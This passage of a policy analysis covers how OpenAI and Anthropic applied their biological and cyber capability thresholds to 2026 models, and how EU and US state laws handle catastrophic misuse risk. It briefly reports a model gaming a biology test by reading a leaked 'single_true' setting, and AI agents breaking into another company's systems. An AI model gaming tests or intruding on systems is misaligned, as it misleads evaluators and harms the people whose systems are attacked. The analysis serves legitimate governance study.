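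OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the numbers behind a precautionary decision. OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. It treated the model as High in biology based on four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The indicative thresholds come from human experts' scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
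|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors planted in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses may still be able to answer correctly, and an attacker might get past the refusal. On the multiple-choice test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided about 16 more. Counting those as correct moved its score from well below the threshold to well above it.

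With refusals counted, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. But the tests are indirect evidence of whether a model meets the definition of the High level. They compare how well models and experts answer questions, whereas the definition concerns novices making a weapon. In Hong's laboratory trial, novices with the leading models of mid-2025 did not clearly do better than those with only the internet. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

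OpenAI tested for Critical ability in biology with four harmless tasks that stand in for designing a pathogen, such as predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Astra scored 0.53 on that task, below the indicative threshold of 0.60, and missed the other three thresholds by wider margins. Those three thresholds came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI describes them as preliminary and difficult to set.

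### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level for cyberattacks

Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

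By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra may have read about these flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unreported flaws in the process.

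Supervised attacks on real software provided more direct evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but could not suggest ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

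This evidence fits the definition only loosely. The first route to Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and the two detailed cases are one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued from these results that Astra fell short. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of caution, at some cost to itself, which is evidence against the view that developers always read their own thresholds leniently. (A Critical rating is also a way of claiming to have the most powerful model.)

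OpenAI's response did not follow its written rule exactly. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra under the 2025 wording. It had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. Ten days later it restarted a large training run it had put on hold, and on September 3 it began releasing Astra.

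OpenAI argued that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. In a test without the separate filters around the model, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Accounts that look risky get a more cautious version. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. OpenAI can restrict one ability while releasing the rest only because the model runs on its servers. With published weights, its only options would have been to release all of Astra's abilities or none.

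### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic also faced a close decision in June 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities but had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic added that this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

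The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help. A model crosses it by substituting for expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A sensible argument for this threshold is that many groups can raise a few million dollars but very few can hire such a specialist, so a model that replaces the specialist would greatly increase the number of groups able to attempt such weapons. A model that only speeds up a team that already has a specialist adds less risk, but it still adds some, and the threshold's wording doesn't account for how much.

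Two weeks before the Mythos 5 decision, Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the old definition, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. The new definition lowers the required damage to the level of COVID-19 but raises the required help from significant assistance to replacing a specialist. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better.

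Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 nearly meets the old threshold's test for help. Whether the model would have crossed the whole threshold depends on whether the resulting weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. But a company that can redefine a threshold shortly before applying it has to rely a good deal on public trust.

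The evidence came largely from people working with the models. In one planning exercise on paper, teams of generalist biologists with Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. That looks like a substitute for expertise, although the definition refers to a few hundred people, not to specialists in general. But testers kept finding that the models had weak judgment. Mythos Preview, for example, had been poor at choosing how complicated an experiment should be. In September, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, and it released the related Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before.

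MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the September decision and found that most of it came from these human-run tests, where the model fell short in strategic judgment, original ideas and technical guidance. The tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one expert who was unusually good or bad at getting help from a model could change the conclusion.

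Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic did not apply a precautionary classification. Its 2024 policy had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and "a much less clear judgment" seems unlikely to have met that standard. The practical difference may be small, since crossing CB-2 would mainly have committed Anthropic to extending its existing protections to more kinds of request. Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry at this level, including security that would stop even well-funded attackers from stealing the model, but it has not promised to meet that recommendation on its own.

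### How much help is too much

"Meaningful" and "significant" help could refer to almost any amount. For example, the results of Hong's trial were consistent with anything from a large reduction in novices' success rate to more than a doubling, and no framework specifies how large an increase would count.

One way to choose a figure is to work backwards from a release limit. Righetti's central estimates for a bioterrorist epidemic make this possible, at least for science graduates. He assumes that 1% of these 20 million people could make the virus without further help from AI. Suppose a model raised that share by one percentage point:

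- 200,000 more people could make the virus in a laboratory.
- About 26% of them, or 52,000, could also manage everything outside the laboratory.
- At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.00156 attempts a year.
- One attempt in five would start an epidemic, and an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

By this estimate, each percentage point added to the share of capable graduates adds about 780 expected deaths a year. Under the invented rule at the start, which limits added deaths to 50 a year, the model could be released only if it raised that share by no more than 0.064 points, from 1% to 1.064%.

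No experiment could check that, because a trial would need about 390,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change. A trial with 100 people in each group could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 11%, which by the same arithmetic would mean 7,800 added deaths a year. The threshold also depends on how often people attempt such attacks, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If they did so ten times less often, which is within Righetti's range, the permitted rise would be 0.64 percentage points and the trial would need about 5,000 people in each group.

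A laboratory trial can therefore reveal a disastrous level of help, but it can't confirm that a model stays within a strict limit. This is a fair defence of the vague wording, since neither the risk estimate nor the test is precise enough to support an exact figure, but it is a weaker defence of giving no figure at all. A developer could state that it would treat a tenfold rise in novices' success as crossing the threshold, whatever else it found, and outsiders could hold it to that.

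Vague wording matters less if the company resolves doubts cautiously, as OpenAI did with Astra. But the same wording would have allowed the opposite decision, and nobody outside the company could have shown that decision was wrong.

### Worn-out tests and internal judges

A test helps rule out danger only while some models fail it. Once every new model passes, a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from earlier ones. Models have quickly reached this point on some tests. OpenAI retired the tests it had used to identify High ability in cybersecurity because models had become too good at them, and it may retire two of the four biology tests in the table for the same reason.

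Tests can also accidentally give models information they aren't meant to have. One of OpenAI's older biology tests asked a model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling it that only one would. Some versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak, which scores alone would not have revealed, by reading the records of what the models had done, and retired the test.

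When written tests are no longer informative, decisions depend more on expert judgment and on slow studies with human participants. The studies provide better evidence about real attacks, but they are expensive and involve few people, and a company releasing a new model every few months has little time for them. OpenAI rewrote its framework partly to allow more frequent releases, with automated tests for every model and deeper studies only occasionally.

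The developer also decides what the evidence means. At OpenAI, executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final determination. Companies have reasons to decide internally, since they know their models best, publishing some of the evidence would help attackers, and no established body yet exists to make the decision for them. But Anthropic believes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

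Outside checks are growing but remain partial. Irregular and SecureBio tested Astra before release and reported what it could do, but OpenAI decided which level that amounted to. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and shares an unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It must obtain a full outside review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself require an outside review.

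### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for the possibility that a less careful company will release an equally dangerous model. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other company did, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

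The last condition requires little. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 61% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how the company calculates the risk its own release would add, and that calculation is difficult.

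Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In its rewritten policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

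The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a "highly capable" model, meaning one able to automate AI research, in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match them or wait. Neither commitment covers a model that could help to make novel weapons but could not automate AI research, so the policy now contains no firm promise to stop because of deliberate-misuse risk. Anthropic states that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

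The argument about the least careful developer is reasonable when the same help would be available elsewhere the next day, because a pause by one company then does little good. It is less convincing for a company that is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic called Mythos 5 its most capable model on cyber tasks, and OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model. Attackers could not already get either model's capabilities from a careless competitor. Anthropic's clause about having the lead takes this into account only for models that can automate research.

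Anthropic's policy does make it harder for the company to quietly use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how its models compare with its competitors' and acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. Anthropic can drop these duties, as it can the thresholds. It revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, publishing a list of the changes each time.

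## What the law now requires AI developers to assess

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, but several laws now require large developers to have one. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. All four require developers to look for very large harms, but none specifies how much risk is unacceptable.

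### Compute and revenue as first tests

Under all four laws, the amount of compute used to train a model can trigger an assessment. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

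The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the original training run. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but falls outside all three state laws.

The states then apply a revenue test. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts such as its intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford a study, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. These laws would not require a company with revenue of $400 million to test whether its model helps poisoners before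 publishing the weights.

New York's original bill instead covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It would have applied to the smaller company if its training run was expensive enough. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

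### The EU Act and "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The Act's preamble mentions intentional misuse, lower barriers to making weapons, and help with finding and exploiting software flaws.

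Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it by up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is from a different part of the Act. It means using an AI system in a way that doesn't fit its intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring and policing, to evaluate the risks of such misuse. Those duties have not yet taken effect, and a general chatbot does not become a high-risk system merely because a criminal could use it. The phrase that applies to developers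 of general-purpose models is "reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The practical difference may be small, because foreseeing the effects of a misuse requires foreseeing the misuse itself.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers may follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

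Signatories must assess certain risks for every model in this class. Two of them, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, mainly involve deliberate misuse. For each of these risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above the level the model has reached. The developer must also explain which tiers it considers acceptable and why.

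The developer must also leave a safety margin. The Code gives three reasons: testers may not have found everything the model can do, the model's abilities may improve after the assessment, and attackers may get round the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer considers a model acceptable if fewer than 20% of novices can complete a dangerous task with its help. In a trial, 15% succeed. If success rates in earlier trials were typically only two-thirds of what users later achieved, the developer should plan for about 22%, so the model is not acceptable.

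A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The Code therefore sets a limit on release, unlike the three state laws, and each signatory chooses its own level. But the signatory must justify that choice to the EU's AI Office, and the Commission can order safeguards or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A recall would have little effect on open weights that people had already downloaded.

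The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, create no materially different route to harm, and have no known difference that would be likely to increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need the independent outside evaluators that the Code otherwise expects. This sensibly reduces the work for minor updates, and it keeps the risk from rising with each release as long as the tests can still detect differences between the models.

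### "Foreseeable and material risk" in three states

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. The text of SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describes a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

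- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escaped the control of its developer or user

New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees a common state model emerging.

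None of the laws attaches a probability to "foreseeable" or "material". Their natural reading excludes far-fetched scenarios and trivial risks without requiring that harm be likely. In the earlier invented example, a release raised the frequency of an attack that kills 10,000 people from once to twice a century. An attack in any given year would remain improbable, but the added risk is foreseeable and most people would call it material. The original RAISE bill was narrower. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a phrase close to the tort rules on intervening crimes.

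The severity figures are clearer, but they leave out harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped criminals carry out 1,000 ransomware attacks that each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. A poisoning that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would also fall short.

The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Marginal risk is therefore measured against sources such as textbooks and websites, and a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. This is stricter than the company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released something comparable.

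### What the duties amount to

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards, and reviews the assessments and safeguards before release. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter. Neither state sets the thresholds or specifies how good the safeguards must be.

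By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It may publish these at the same time as the model, so nobody outside the company has a legal right to read the assessment first. It can redact whatever would endanger trade secrets, public safety or national security.

In effect, these laws require a company to follow the framework it has chosen until it changes it. A company that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million in California. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that sets strict thresholds therefore takes on more legal risk than one that sets loose ones, which discourages strict thresholds. The main counterweight is publicity, since competitors, employees and journalists can see when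 a company changes a threshold. California and Illinois also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger.

New York and Illinois each bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. These requirements are administrative. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not cover the model's capabilities.

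Illinois requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. The auditor may see unredacted documents but can't have a financial interest in the company or be paid according to the result. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits from 2030, with the delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require audits.

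The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Such an audit could expose a company that skipped a promised test, but it could not fail one for accepting too much risk if the company's own framework allowed it.

Incident reports give little warning of misuse. Deliberate misuse counts as a "critical safety incident" only if a catastrophic risk has already caused harm, or if unauthorised access to a model's weights has led to death or injury. If a model gave a poisoner expert-level help but police stopped the poisoning, the developer would not have to report the case.

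| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Models | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue for full duties | No minimum | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
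| Likelihood | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Severity | Significant impact that can spread at scale | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Assessment | Required, with simulated attacks | Under the company's own framework | Under the company's own framework | Under the company's own framework |
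| Safeguards | Must mitigate systemic risks | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | As the framework provides |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Company discloses any outside role | Company discloses any outside role | Annual compliance audit |
| Largest fine | 3% of world turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

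For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is $600 million, while California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million.

### The release limits that California and New York gave up

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It generally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties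 or at least $500 million of damage.

That was a true release limit, worded like the chemical law TSCA. A court could have applied it to a developer whose own policy was lax. But nobody would have known in advance what "unreasonable" meant, so a developer that misjudged it might have learned of its mistake only in a lawsuit after a disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, he then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 turned those recommendations into law. It dropped the release limit, which addressed the complaint about burdens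 on developers, but it kept the compute threshold and so did less to address the complaint about small models.

New York took a similar path. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes the original bill, which forbade releasing a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act omits the prohibition and preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, so the old dispute over intervening crimes could return in a misuse case.

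Both legislatures wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This wording resembles the sliding scale courts have used in pollution cases, but it appears in the legislative findings, which impose no duty.

### The federal position and enforcement so far

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, Keith (2026) reported on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. For now, the debate in Washington is mostly about whether federal rules should preempt, or override, state rules.

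In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The order is not a statute and did not repeal any state AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the commission has this power.

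Federal pressure has also stopped a state bill without a court ruling. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed requiring safety plans from developers above the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. The White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

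On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

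The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, gives the fullest account of the bill's tiers. Large developers would publish frameworks and undergo annual audits, much as in Illinois. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, which would judge whether the company's framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk to an "acceptable level".

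That would be a real change, because somebody other than the developer would judge the level of risk as well as the paperwork. The bill still wouldn't set a numerical limit. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, gives the standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Companies might shop for lenient verifiers, although the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence.

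As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the bill must start again if it doesn't pass before then. It would also need either enough votes to override a veto or the signature of the president, whose administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

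Enforcement has barely begun. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and in California only the attorney general can sue. No penalties under the EU Act's rules for these models or under SB 53 appear to be public. In January 2027, California's emergency services office and attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which may be the first official account of what developers are reporting.

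### A novice planning a cyberattack

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is about to release a hosted model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. In its tests, novices complete 8% of practice break-ins with a search engine and 12% with the model (these figures are invented). The model explains methods and drafts a plan, but the novice carries out every step. Most attacks of this kind would cost a victim a few million dollars, though one might by chance shut down a hospital network.

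In the EU, the company must assess this misuse because the model is above the compute threshold, and signatories of the Code must examine the risk of cyberattacks for every such model. Whether the company must add safeguards is less certain. The Code covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those made possible by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and a rise of four percentage points in novices' success rate may not qualify. But if the testers suspect that they found only half of the help available, the safety margin raises the estimated success rate from 8% to 16%. The company could place that result in a tier it considers acceptable, and the AI Office could disagree.

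California does not require the company to assess this misuse, even if the cyberattack would do $5 billion of damage. The state's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person is in charge throughout. The New York and Illinois laws will not require the assessment either once they apply. The company must still publish a framework for the risks these laws cover, though in Illinois only from 2028.

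A company may have promised more than the law requires. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers help to human hackers. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own "frontier AI framework", but defines that framework as the company's protocols for catastrophic risk. A company could therefore argue that its promises about human hackers aren't legally part of the framework, and it isn't clear whether that argument would succeed.

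The answer changes if the novice only names a target and leaves the model to plan and carry out the attack, because the conduct then probably has no meaningful human oversight. If there is a foreseeable and material risk that one attack would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the company must assess that risk and apply whatever safeguards its framework provides. This distinction is awkward for deliberate misuse, since a model's skilled advice can make a person dangerous even if the person still carries out the attack, and the criminal's intent and the victim's losses could be the same in both cases.

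For chemical and biological weapons, the state laws cover a model that only gives advice, but the help must be "expert-level". Help that modestly improves a novice's chances of success might not qualify, no matter how many novices receive it.

SB 1047 would have treated the original case differently. Its definition included a model "providing precise instructions" for one or more cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the draft plans were precise enough and the likely damage large enough, the company would have had to take reasonable care over safeguards and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Under the laws in force, the company decides first how much added risk is acceptable, and only the European Commission can overrule it.

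## Choosing the level when the probability is uncertain

Under current law, developers mostly decide for themselves how much misuse risk to accept, without knowing how likely misuse is. But to decide whether a precaution is justified, a developer only has to judge whether that probability is above or below a threshold. The threshold is far lower for doing a study than for delaying the release.

### A trigger based on cost

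Suppose that releasing a model would, with probability p, lead to misuse that does harm H. A precaution costs C, and if the misuse would otherwise happen, the precaution has a chance q of averting the harm. On average it averts p × q × H, so it is worth taking when

p × q × H > C, or p > C/(qH)

The table applies this to a $2 million study and a delay that costs $200 million, with q at 0.5 for both. All the figures are invented.

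| Harm from misuse | The study is worth its cost if the probability is above | The delay is worth its cost if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.4% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 0.004% | 0.4% |

In both rows, the probability that justifies a delay is 100 times the probability that justifies a study, because the delay costs 100 times as much. The size of the harm cancels out of the comparison, and so does q if it is the same for both precautions. A developer can therefore use this ratio without knowing whether misuse would do $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. This is a strong reason to set the assessment trigger far below the release limit, since the ratio depends mainly on costs, which developers know much better than they know the risk.

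The same rule can be stated in terms of expected harm, p × H. The study is worth its cost when expected harm is above $4 million, and the delay when it is above $400 million, whatever the mix of probability and severity. This is the sliding scale from the leaded-gasoline case, *Ethyl*, with dollar thresholds added. If a government would spend $10 million to prevent one death, those thresholds correspond to 0.4 and 40 expected deaths, close to the 1 and 50 in the invented rule at the start.

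A study averts harm only if it detects the danger and the developer acts on the result. Suppose the study flags 80% of the models that would lead to the $1 billion harm, and a delay then averts the harm 62.5% of the time, so q is again 0.5 overall. Suppose it also flags 5% of harmless models, and every flag leads to the $200 million delay. The study is then worth ordering only if the probability of harm is above about 3.4%, instead of 0.4%. Even if the study were free, the threshold would be 2.9%. False alarms cost much more here than the study, so a developer could gain more from an accurate test than from a cheap one. The assessment trigger is still only about a tenth of the 32% at which the developer should delay without a study.

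### What the formula leaves out

A developer will count its own lost sales in C, but a delay also deprives users of the model's benefits. If users lose $300 million of benefits on top of the company's $200 million, C rises to $500 million, and delaying to avert a $1 billion harm breaks even only when the misuse is certain. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford University's AI governance programme, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) agree that benefits should count but doubt that anyone can yet measure them well enough. Productivity gains spread thinly through the economy, and it is unclear how to weigh them against deaths in a terrorist attack. Caputo and colleagues would concentrate on harm until the measurements improve. That makes the rule stricter than a full accounting would, but a company that could enter its own estimate of the benefits could justify nearly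 any release.

The formula also treats the harm as if it fell on whoever pays for the precaution. In practice, the company pays for the study and strangers suffer the attack. If a company expects to bear only 5% of a $1 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will set H at $50 million. The study then seems worthwhile only at a probability above 8%, and the delay never seems worthwhile. Two people who agree on every fact about a model could therefore reach opposite decisions if one counts only the company's losses and the other includes the victims' losses.

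Finally, a company that delays a release can still go ahead later, but it can't take back weights it has published. If a company could withdraw a hosted model once misuse appeared and so avoid 90% of a $100 billion harm, only $10 billion would depend on the release decision, and a $200 million delay would be worth its cost if the probability of misuse were above 4%. With published weights, the whole $100 billion depends on the decision, and the threshold falls to 0.4%. Waiting also gives the developer time to learn more about the risk, which is valuable even if the misuse never happens.

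### How much risk other industries accept

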